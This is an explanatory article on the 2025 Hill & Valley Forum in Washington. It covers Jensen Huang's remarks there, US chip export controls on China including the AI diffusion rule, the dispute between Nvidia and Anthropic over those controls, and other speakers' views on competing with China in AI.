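# The Hill & Valley Forum of 2025: Jensen Huang, chip export controls and the Trump administration

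## The forum of 30 April 2025 and the chip rules at the time

The Hill & Valley Forum is a yearly meeting in Washington where technology executives and investors talk with members of Congress and government officials, mostly about national security and competition with China. Jacob Helberg, an author and adviser to the data-analysis company Palantir, founded it with two investors, Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund and Christian Garrett of 137 Ventures. It began as an idea for a get-together of 40 people, at four tables of ten, according to *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (Axios, 2025). Helberg told Axios that Washington had then seen technology companies as detached from the national interest, while much of Silicon Valley saw Washington as a nuisance, and that the forum worked as a translator between them. The 2025 forum was the fourth, and The Washington Times (2025)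 expected hundreds of people at its speeches and panels. *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* (Newcomer) called it the largest of the four. The next forum took place on 24 March 2026 in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium (Munis, 2026).

The 2025 forum was a day-long event at the US Capitol on Wednesday 30 April, about 100 days into Donald Trump's second term. Its theme, according to the Hill & Valley Forum's website, was "Rebuilding Industrial Power in the AI Era", and the session titles reflected it, covering energy and mineral supply chains, AI factories and the return of US manufacturing, and the "arsenal of democracy". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, uses the term "AI factory" for a data centre that turns electricity into AI output. In May, the founders added the 2025 sessions to Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett's *The Hill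 & Valley Forum Podcast* (2023). According to its notes, the day opened with remarks by the founders, and then Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, spoke for about 23 minutes on electricity and minerals. In other recordings, Senator Bill Hagerty discusses trade and taxes, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, discusses his book *The Technological Republic*.

Politicians from both parties attended. The Washington Times listed the Democratic senators Jeanne Shaheen and Jack Reed, the Republican senators Mike Lee and Jim Banks, and the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. The companies included Nvidia, Oracle, Google, OpenAI, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, was among the headline names. The mood favored the Trump administration more than the guest list did. Bloomberg Law, in *Silicon Valley Comes to DC to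 Push for More AI, Less Government* (2025), described executives lavishing praise on the administration and its cuts to the federal government.

Helberg was an organiser and host of the forum, and also Trump's nominee for under secretary of state, in the post that handles economic policy and trade. He was therefore hosting senators who had yet to vote on his confirmation, in front of companies whose business abroad his future office could affect. Both roles were public (the founders' own podcast notes give his title as "designate"), but the overlap makes the forum hard to classify as either an industry event or a government one.

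Protesters interrupted Karp's session. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign-policy magazine, reported two protesters, the first of whom shouted from the auditorium balcony that Palantir's AI was killing Palestinians. Karp answered, "Mostly terrorists, that's true." Palantir had agreed the year before to supply Israel with technology for war-related missions. Combs (2025), in *Palantir's Alex Karp tells pro-Palestine protester she is 'product of an evil force'*, described only one protester and more than ten minutes of sparring. The timestamps on the forum's recording show about six and a half minutes, including Karp's reflections on free speech. That is the better figure unless the founders trimmed the recording.

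### What the United States already barred from China

Much of the discussion of China that day, including Huang's remarks, assumed some knowledge of two sets of American export controls, which forbid certain sales abroad or require a government licence for them. One set already applied to China, and the other was due to take effect for the rest of the world on 15 May.

Chips are one of the few places where governments can intervene to slow a rival's AI. Unlike software, which anyone can copy, processors have to be physically shipped, and training a leading model takes thousands of them running together for months. Most come from Nvidia, which had over 80% of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do this work, according to Fortune (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, explained in its *Framework for Artificial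 Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it had acted against China because it had concluded that the Chinese military and intelligence services would use advanced AI for battlefield planning, autonomous weapons, weapons design and mass surveillance.

In October 2022, the US government began requiring licences to send advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China. A year later it changed the technical thresholds and extended the controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were buying. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips depend on. Nvidia's leading processors had been off the Chinese market since 2022 (Fortune, 2025).

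The thresholds use total processing performance (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls in the strictest category, and a lighter category begins at 2,400. A further test for performance density (TPP divided by the area of the chip) covers small chips that a buyer might combine.

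Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the TPP limit. The chip performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368. But TPP measures only calculation speed, and when an AI model answers questions, its speed is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves to and from memory. The H20's memory bandwidth was at least as high as that of Nvidia's H100, which the company could not sell to China.

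The Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. It also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its bandwidth for links between chips. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. One think tank judged that the machine on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model was likely already in breach of US restrictions, according to *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story republished by Fidelity.

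Formally, this was a licence requirement, not a ban, though Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) reported it as a bar on sales, and in the short run the effect was much the same. Nvidia warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion, its estimate of what it would lose on H20 stock and on supplies it had already promised to buy.

This was the figure available at the time of the forum, and it turned out to be too high. Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion in its results on 28 May. In addition to the charge, it lost $2.5 billion in sales of H20s that it could not ship before the quarter ended on 27 April, and it expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. Its revenue for the quarter ending in April was still $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier.

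### How the AI diffusion rule worked

The AI diffusion rule applied worldwide, unlike the H20 requirement, which covered only China and a few other countries. The Biden administration issued the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. When the forum met, fifteen days before that deadline, the new administration had not said publicly what it would do with the rule. It dropped the rule in May, just before the deadline.

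The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. The bureau's explanation of the rule listed the groups of countries without numbering them. Lawyers, including the firm Perkins Coie, called the groups tiers, and the name remained in use.

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies. Six were outside Europe: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The European twelve were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. Companies with their headquarters there could buy without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train the most advanced models.
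- Tier 2 was every country in neither of the other groups. It took in close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Officials would go on presuming that the answer to a licence application was no.

Nearly all the new rules applied to the middle tier. Each country in that tier had a total cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027. Officials would presume that licence applications should be approved until a country reached its cap, and refuse them after that.

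The cap of 790,000,000 TPP was equivalent to about 49,900 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 is about 49,900. The White House (2025) rounded this to 50,000 "advanced GPUs" without naming a model, but it almost certainly used the H100, because the same division reproduces its other round numbers. Since the cap applied to processing power and not the number of chips, a country that bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each more than twice as powerful, would have reached it with fewer than half as many.

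| Limit in a middle-tier country | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The small-order exemption let a university or hospital buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these chips did not count against the country's cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to qualify. A government could double its country's cap by giving Washington security assurances. A company that ran data centres could apply to become a "validated end user", which would give it its own allowance if it met strict requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and staff.

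That last route meant a country could have had many more chips than its cap of 50,000. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the bureau confirmed that chips going to validated users would not count against the national cap, and several such companies could operate in one country. Each company's allowance grew every quarter through 2026. The bureau had set it to stay about twelve months, or one chip generation, behind the cluster it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. Tier 1 companies could get a single approval covering most of the world, but had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies had to keep half of theirs in the United States.

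The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model and can more easily remove its safeguards. The bureau required a licence to export the weights of any unpublished model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would by default refuse licences for exports outside tier 1. Tier 1 companies could still store such weights in middle-tier countries if they met security conditions, some of which would not take effect until January 2026.

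The rule did not restrict published ("open-weight") models. None was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the bureau judged that for now their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any unpublished model weaker than the best published one, because the bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model when they could download a better one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as open models improved. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet.

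### The case for the rule and Nvidia's objection

The Biden administration had two worries that the controls on China did not address. The first was that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. This is a form of chip diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The second was where the largest AI systems would be located. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, added that partner countries would still share broadly in the benefits.

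Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, objected the same day in a statement on the company's blog, calling the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret". He argued that the rule would do nothing for security, that it would control technology already common in gaming PCs, and that it would weaken the American lead by restricting the sales and competition that had produced it. Writing a week before Trump's second term began, he praised the first Trump administration by contrast.

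The point about gaming PCs is weak, because the bureau had widened an existing exception so that chips not meant for data centres could go without a licence to anywhere outside tier 3. The charge of secrecy is stronger. The White House cited ten months of talks with industry, Congress and allies, but the rule took legal effect on the day it was announced, before public comments were taken. Finkle's claim of competitive damage was a forecast. Nvidia had an obvious interest in it, but a country that could not get enough American chips would have had a reason to look for others. However, the makers of the best Chinese alternatives were short of manufacturing capacity, partly because of the controls on chipmaking machines, and the rule did not last long enough to show how far middle-tier buyers would have turned to them.

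## What Jensen Huang said on stage and to reporters

Huang spoke publicly in two settings on 30 April 2025, on subjects that hardly overlapped. On stage, Helberg interviewed him about AI factories, robots and jobs. In a separate, brief meeting with reporters, he talked about export rules and China. Accounts often combine the two. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia asks US government to ease AI GPU export rules* presents the press remarks as made "at the Hill and Valley Forum". Neither an unofficial Chinese translation of the whole interview, *Jensen Huang 於 Hill & Valley Forum 2025 的訪談逐字稿*, nor the forum's own summary of the session, reposted in Lifeboat Foundation's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, mentions export controls.

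### The stage interview

Helberg began by asking what an AI factory is, and Huang answered by dividing AI into three layers. The first is the technology, which is software that a machine learns instead of a person writing it. The second is the AI factory, which makes tokens, the small units of text, image or other data that AI models read and produce. "It does one thing every single day: It's producing tokens," he said, as quoted in Confino (2025), *Jensen Huang says all companies will have a secondary 'AI factory'*. The third is everything that other industries, from health care and education to engineering, do with the tokens.

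Huang expected the second layer to spread into ordinary manufacturing. A company that makes lawn mowers, construction equipment or cars would run one factory for the machines and another for the AI that steers them. He thought every carmaker would do this within ten years. He did not explain why a carmaker would want its own AI factory when it could rent the computing power.

Huang said that a one-gigawatt AI factory costs $60 billion, which he compared to Boeing's annual revenue, and that 100-megawatt factories were already common. At the same rate, each of those would cost $6 billion. He expected "us" to build about seven to ten gigawatts in the foreseeable future, without saying whether he meant Nvidia's customers or the whole country. At $60 billion per gigawatt, that would cost $420–600 billion. In May, according to the transcript published by the Milken Institute (2025), he put the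 price at $50–60 billion per gigawatt and expected tens of gigawatts over about ten years, which would cost at least $1 trillion. Much of that money would go on chips, and Nvidia sells most of them.

Huang based his jobs forecast on this construction. Each factory takes about three years to complete and needs carpenters, steelworkers, electricians and plumbers, so he thought skilled tradespeople would be the scarce workers in this boom, as software engineers had been in earlier ones. He expected some jobs to disappear, new ones to appear and all jobs to change. He argued that people would lose work to other people who used AI, not to AI itself. As evidence, he said that every software engineer at Nvidia had an AI assistant and the company was still hiring. But Nvidia was growing very fast, and a company in that position can keep hiring after a productivity gain that would eliminate jobs elsewhere.

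Helberg then cited Apple chief executive Tim Cook's remark that a lack of precise robot arms was holding back iPhone production in the United States. Huang replied that advanced manufacturing depends on software, not cheap labour. He wanted companies to build each new factory first as a "digital twin", a complete simulation for testing the layout and planning output. He said Nvidia does this with its chips and spends about $20 billion developing each chip family. He expected factories to mass-produce robots in about five years, half the time self-driving cars had needed, because a robot can work in a restricted space while a car has to be able to drive on every street in a city.

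In the question closest to policy, Huang was asked what the US government should do to win the AI race. He replied that the contest has no clock and is an "infinite game", in which the aim is to stay in play, and that most people are bad at such games. He then went back through his layers. On the first, he said the US must understand who has the talent, and that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese. The second, he said, needs energy. On the third, he said the United States had gained the most from the last industrial revolution, having applied other people's inventions faster than anyone else. He therefore wanted Americans to retrain and to use AI without fear of it. He did not criticise the export rules in his answer, although the question was an obvious opportunity to do so.

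### Half of the world's AI researchers

"Chinese" can mean people from China or people in China. The Chinese translation of the interview uses 華人, which means people of Chinese descent wherever they live. An unofficial English version, *Jensen explaining how to win the AI race*, uses "Chinese".

The best-known count comes from MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute in Chicago. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker* looked at researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. About 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States. Huang's figure is about right for the share of leading researchers who come from China, but far too high for the share who work there. The count leaves out less prominent researchers and was already more than two years old when Huang spoke. Huang himself pointed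 out in May, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), that many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are from China.

Huang's claim that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese changed as he and Nvidia repeated it. The day after the forum, an Nvidia spokesperson described China as a country "with half of the world's AI researchers", which is a claim about where researchers are, not where they come from. In the Stratechery interview, Huang said that 50% of researchers are Chinese, then a few minutes later used the same figure for the share of developers in the Chinese market. By October, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia CEO* (2025), he was warning against a policy that "causes America to lose half of the world's developers". Developers are a much larger group than researchers, and MacroPolo's count does not cover them.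 The argument for selling chips to China relies on the later versions of the claim, which have the least evidence.

### What he told reporters

Speaking to reporters, Huang asked for a different diffusion rule. "We need to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world," he said (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). He did not know what the new rule would be, but said it had to recognise that the world had "changed fundamentally" since the old one came out three and a half months earlier. He did not say what had changed, though the most likely candidate is DeepSeek's R1, a strong Chinese reasoning model released a week after the old rule.

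Huang said "China is not behind", then asked himself whether it was ahead and answered, "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." He also singled out Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that designs its own AI chips. Cove, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is 'right behind' in AI*, quoted him calling it "one of the most formidable technology companies in the world", and Tom's Hardware has a longer version in which he praised its computing, networking and software. He did not separate chips from AI models, so it is hard to tell exactly what he thought was close. The only point he repeated from the stage was that this was a "long-term, infinite race".

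### The argument that limits help Chinese chipmakers

These remarks were the start of an argument that Huang filled in over the rest of the year. It has four steps.

1. China's technology is close to America's. He said this to reporters on 30 April.
2. Buyers who cannot get American chips will buy Chinese ones. The reports of his press remarks have only a hint of this, in his comment that AI was an industry "we will have to compete for". He spelled it out in a closed meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which the press reported over the next two days. "Our absence will not stop demand," he told the members, according to Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, and he added that Huawei was already building AI data centres in third countries.
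3. Developers follow the hardware. He set this out in the Stratechery interview, at the Computex trade show in Taiwan. The more chips of one kind are in use, the more developers write for them. That improves the applications, which sells more chips. Nvidia's own position rests on this loop, through CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips.
4. Export limits therefore cost the United States influence. On 30 April he only implied this. In May he said that the diffusion rule would cause America to lose its lead, and that if Nvidia stayed out of China, a Chinese platform would grow up there and spread around the world.

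A senior committee staff member told Nellis (2025, *Nvidia raised concerns about Huawei's growing AI capabilities to US lawmakers*) that if a future open Chinese model were tuned to run best on Huawei's chips, it could create worldwide demand for them. In December, Huang offered 5G as a precedent (CSIS, 2025, *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*). He said people thought other countries' policies had confined Huawei to China, but China had a billion phone users, and Huawei used that scale to export.

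His tone varied more than his argument. According to a 22 May headline, he called export control "a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). In December, after meeting Republican senators, he said that he had always supported export control and explained that American companies should have "the best and the most and first" (Fortune, 2025). Giving American companies priority is a much weaker policy than keeping chips from China.

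The argument is stronger for sales to other countries than for sales to China. A data-centre company in the Gulf or South-East Asia can choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and if Washington turns it away, the United States may lose a customer and get little in return. Sales to China have a drawback that the four steps leave out, because Chinese AI companies would get the computing power at once, while the benefit to American influence would come later, if it came. The argument also depends on the quality and supply of Chinese chips. If they are already good and plentiful, the controls achieve little. If they are poor and scarce and will stay that way, the controls work and there is no rival platform to fear. Huang's case is strongest if the chips are poor now and about to improve quickly, so it depends heavily on a forecast of their progress.

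### Anthropic's case for controls, and Nvidia's answer

Anthropic argued the opposite to the Commerce Department that same week, asking the government to keep the diffusion rule and tighten it. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) is dated 29 April, and it published a shorter version, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), on the day of the forum.

The case for export controls starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If computing power decides who leads, then restricting chips slows competitors, and the effect grows over time because the export limit stays fixed while American chips keep improving. Anthropic wrote that chips double in power about every two years, and that by 2027 countries with older chips could face training costs ten times higher. At that rate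 a tenfold gap takes nearly seven years to develop, so the figure makes sense only if the buyer is limited to chips from about 2020, the year of Nvidia's A100.

Anthropic also had data on China's progress in chips and AI training. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, performed 1.04 trillion operations a second per watt, half the 2.08 trillion of Nvidia's GB200. Only about a fifth of the earlier Ascend 910B chips came off the production line without defects. According to the research group Epoch AI, American labs had been increasing their training compute fivefold each year since late 2021, and Chinese labs threefold. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by a factor of (5 ÷ 3)³, or about 4.6, over three years.

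DeepSeek supports this case less clearly than Anthropic suggested. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named the chip embargo as the company's main constraint and said that Chinese labs needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same result, which shows that the controls hurt. But DeepSeek still came close to the American labs, partly with chips it had bought before the controls applied. Huang told Stratechery that there was "no question" that the restrictions had spurred the Chinese on.

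Anthropic and Huang's underlying disagreement was about time. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought that the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage. On that view, a lead of two or three years could decide the competition, even if the controls helped Huawei in the 2030s. Huang saw the competition as an infinite game in which no lead is decisive, so the long-run loss of customers mattered much more to him.

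Anthropic asked for three changes:

- Middle-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips through agreements between governments.
- The small orders that need no licence should be smaller than 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could place many orders just under the limit. According to Tom's Hardware, officials were already considering 500.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security should have more money for enforcement.

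The public quarrel between Nvidia and Anthropic was about Anthropic's mention of smugglers who hid processors in a fake pregnancy bump and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions* reported that an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC on Thursday 1 May that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales". Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied through Fortune that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that it stood by its submission.

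Nvidia was wrong to call the two smuggling stories tall tales, since both cases happened, in 2022 and 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled*. But they were poor evidence for Anthropic's point, because the woman with the false belly was carrying 200 ordinary computer processors, which do not train AI models. The documented cases Anthropic cited, worth hundreds of millions of dollars, were better evidence. Huang had been certain that smugglers were not getting Nvidia's chips to China, but he no longer was when House members questioned him in December 2026, as CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) noted.

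Each company was arguing for its own business. The week after the forum, Huang told CNBC that China would probably be a $50 billion market in two or three years and that missing it would be a "tremendous loss", Fortune (2025) reported. By Computex, he was saying it was already worth $50 billion a year. Nvidia's total sales were then running at about $176 billion a year.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and other Chinese labs, which the controls keep short of computing power. Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, designs chips that compete with Nvidia's. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, counts the leading AI labs among the companies that want protection from foreign rivals. But Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that in September 2025 it had stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That presumably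 cost Anthropic some sales, so commercial interest cannot fully explain its position.

Anthropic has since used stronger language. In January 2026, when the Trump administration was about to allow sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison does not address Huang's argument that China could soon buy such chips from someone else, which North Korea could not do with nuclear weapons.

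### How the argument has held up

Evidence since April 2025 weakens the first step, at least for chips. In December Huang told CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the United States was "generations ahead" on chips, which is very different from "very, very close". The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that month that Huawei was struggling to meet demand at home, and that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power. The committee wants strict controls and chose its facts to support them, but one of those facts was a report that Huawei's own chief executive thought Americans exaggerated how good its chips were.

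Huawei cannot supply its home market, so it has few chips to spare for the Gulf, which weakens the second step too, for now. Its chips' poor efficiency is probably the smaller problem, since Huawei can link more of them together to match an Nvidia system and, as Huang pointed out, China has twice as much energy as the United States.

Huang answered in December that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20–30%. *The Diffusion Rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, put China's total computing power at about a tenth of America's. If the two industries started that far apart and kept to his growth rates, China would catch up in about five years. This estimate is crude because existing computing power is different from yearly output, and few industries double five years in a row, especially without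 the best chipmaking machines. Still, it shows that it can be reasonable both to say "generations ahead" and to worry seriously about the long term.

Even if the growth is real, the ban on Nvidia's chips may not have caused it. Witnesses at a House hearing in November 2025 blamed gaps in the controls, including weak enforcement and allies with looser rules, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). Huang's interviewer at Stratechery, who agreed with him about chips, similarly complained that Washington was restricting the chips while letting China buy the machines to make its own.

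China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips, and Huang's April remark holds up well on models. In December 2025 he said that the best American models were about six months ahead and that China was "way ahead" on open-source ones. A year later, the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models on the market. That matters for the third step, because open Chinese models are the most plausible way for developers abroad to end up on Chinese hardware. But China has stayed close in models while far behind in chips, which is evidence against the view that chips decide everything.

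Beijing's behaviour is the hardest evidence to interpret. China launched a $47 billion fund for its chip industry in May 2024 and has since discouraged its companies from buying from Nvidia. Huang joked to CSIS that Nvidia was probably the first company in history to be "banned on both sides". Mueller, who thinks the controls are a mistake, argues that they push willing Chinese customers towards the self-sufficiency their government wants. But the same facts suggest that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. If so, allowing American sales would not have kept Chinese developers on CUDA for long.

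Approved H200 sales might have tested this argument, but they lasted less than a year. Nvidia stopped shipping the chips to China in November 2026 although it still had the government's approval, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The next month, Huang again argued before Congress that a complete ban would speed up China's own chip industry.

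## How officials, executives and senators described the AI race with China

Huang called AI an infinite game, but many of the other speakers on 30 April described a race against China that one side would win. Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures and a major investor in OpenAI, argued that the country with the better AI model would win the economic race within ten years, according to the session notes in Helberg, Asparouhov and Garrett's *The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast*. The notes summarise 22 recordings from the forum, with topics and timings, but contain few of the speakers' exact words.

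### What the administration's people asked for

Doug Burgum, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted more electricity and spent over half of his 23 minutes on AI's power needs and how fast China was expanding its own supply. Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google, raised the same problem in another session and blamed the state of the American grid.

Burgum also led Trump's National Energy Dominance Council and used the forum to preview its plans. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he wanted the government to stockpile critical minerals, consider investing in companies alongside private financiers, and offer "sovereign risk insurance". Companies normally buy such insurance in case a foreign government seizes their property. Burgum wanted it "not against a foreign country but against our own". The government would have to repay investors' lost capital if a later president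 cancelled a mine or a gas project by executive order.

A mine can take longer than one presidency to pay for itself, so fear of a reversal probably does put investors off. But the insurance would also make it expensive for voters to change energy policy, and Burgum's examples were fossil fuels and mining, which this administration already favoured. (His slogan "map, baby, map", which appears in the same news report, comes from an interview with the Daily Wire and not from the forum.)

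Mike Waltz, speaking as Trump's national security adviser, promised less regulation and a reform of Pentagon contracting that would make it easy for startups to compete, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers, tech execs gather to discuss national security priorities* (2025), published that afternoon. He shared the session with Brian Schimpf, chief executive of Anduril, the kind of company that would benefit. The founders' notes, published on 3 May, call Waltz the nominee for ambassador to the United Nations because Trump had moved him to that job on 1 May, as Amiri (2025) reported in *National security adviser Mike Waltz is tapped for UN in shakeup*.

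Emil Michael, the nominee for under secretary of defense for research and engineering, also wanted the Pentagon to buy more commercial AI. He criticised Americans who invested in Chinese AI companies when there was "a plethora of US companies doing AI to invest in".

His target was Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had reportedly just led a $75 million investment in the Chinese startup behind Manus, an AI agent. The day before the forum, Asparouhov had told reporters that the deal made Benchmark look more like the Chinese Communist Party, and that Benchmark's Bill Gurley would be welcome if he chose to "focus on the West", according to The Washington Times. Michael and Gurley had a history from Uber, where Michael had been an executive and Gurley an early investor.

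The founders applied this test of loyalty unevenly. Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, sent a message presenting her company's refusal to operate in China as a matter of principle. Yet Huang was a headline guest, even though Nvidia had been selling China billions of dollars' worth of chips until the government stopped it that month. If DeepSeek's founder was right about his own company, Chinese labs lacked chips more than anything else, so $75 million from Benchmark probably mattered much less than Nvidia's sales.

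Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke about trade at the dinner. The Singju Post (2025) published a transcript dated 1 May, but Lutnick referred to that day's cabinet meeting, which took place on 30 April. He said companies and governments had promised to invest $6 trillion in the United States, including $2.5 trillion in semiconductors, and he singled out Huang, who was in the audience, for pledging $500 billion. The figures he gave for four technology companies (Nvidia, Apple, Meta and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC) total about $1.7 trillion, and Apple and Meta are not mainly chip companies.

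Lutnick argued that AI would let factories return to the United States. He said automation would bring American production costs close to Asian ones, a tariff would cover the remaining gap, and technicians would earn $75,000 to $125,000 a year keeping the machines running. He also claimed, wrongly, that moving $300 billion of production back would add 1% a year to GDP "for the rest of our lives". In a $30 trillion economy, it would raise output by 1% once, and growth would then return to its previous rate.

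He did not mention an AI race, and many of his complaints were about friendly countries, including South Korea's treatment of American potatoes and India's objections to genetically modified seeds. He also said nothing about export controls, although his department administered them. The diffusion rule was due to take effect in fifteen days, and the head of the company it affected most was in the room.

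### Weapons, open models and minerals

The defence companies described a military race in which AI was one part. Schimpf argued that the Pentagon should make weapons companies compete in something closer to a free market, and that deterring China depended on how much the United States could manufacture. Rob Lehman of Saronic, which builds unmanned boats, wanted the navy to combine them with its traditional ships. Palantir's Karp put more weight on resolve. He said America had to win the AI arms race, and he spent much of his session on Western values and the conviction he thinks great companies need.

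Mike Lee, a Republican senator from Utah, thought regulation was the main obstacle. He said the government issued 100,000 pages of it a year, at a cost of $1.5 trillion, and he wanted every major rule to need Congress's approval. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also warned against overregulating AI when he closed the forum.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. "I don't want the best open weights model to be a Chinese model," he said, as quoted by Newcomer. OpenAI planned to release open models one generation behind its best, and Khosla recommended the same policy. Khosla thought China could win influence abroad by giving away AI doctors and tutors, and that its models would carry Chinese ethics.

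Joshua Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital also backs OpenAI, had similar fears about DeepSeek. He told the audience to treat the moment as "an absolute crisis" even though America was in first place, according to *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex* (Black, 2025).

Keeping the open model one generation behind was a compromise. An open model spreads American technology to developers everywhere, but the Chinese military can use it too, and nobody can take it back. Holding back the newest generation limits what a rival gets and protects OpenAI's main product. But the older model still has to be better than the best free Chinese one, and so far it has not been.

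Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman from New York, said the United States had been complacent about depending on China for minerals such as rare earths, which are used in the magnets in motors and weapons. James Litinsky runs MP Materials, which was building a complete American supply chain for rare earths. He and the other panelists accused China of pushing prices down to ruin competitors. A tax credit makes a mine cheaper to build, but the mine still fails if prices collapse after it opens. Litinsky therefore wanted policies that went beyond tax credits, and Raef Sully of the lithium company Lilac Solutions suggested strategic reserves.

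American dependence on Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, was a more delicate subject. Taiwan's vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim, sent a video offering Taiwan as a partner in AI and in reviving American industry. Khosla, worried about a Chinese invasion, wanted the United States to become independent in semiconductors. These aims conflict somewhat, because the United States would have one less reason to defend Taiwan if it no longer needed the island's factories.

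### Foreign talent and research money

Speakers from both parties and from industry agreed that the United States needed more of the world's best researchers, but the administration was making it harder for many of them to stay. It had stripped international students of their legal status, and the authorities had detained some (Confino, 2025, *Inside Washington's tech summit*).

Khosla said that not having the right immigration was one of the biggest risks to America's lead, and he wanted the government to "proactively go woo" people with doctorates in mathematics, physics or AI. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said the United States would "win this game" if it could "keep the brightest minds here". Josh Wolfe, the founder of the investment firm Lux Capital, hoped for a "brain drain" from China, which would give the United States researchers at China's expense.

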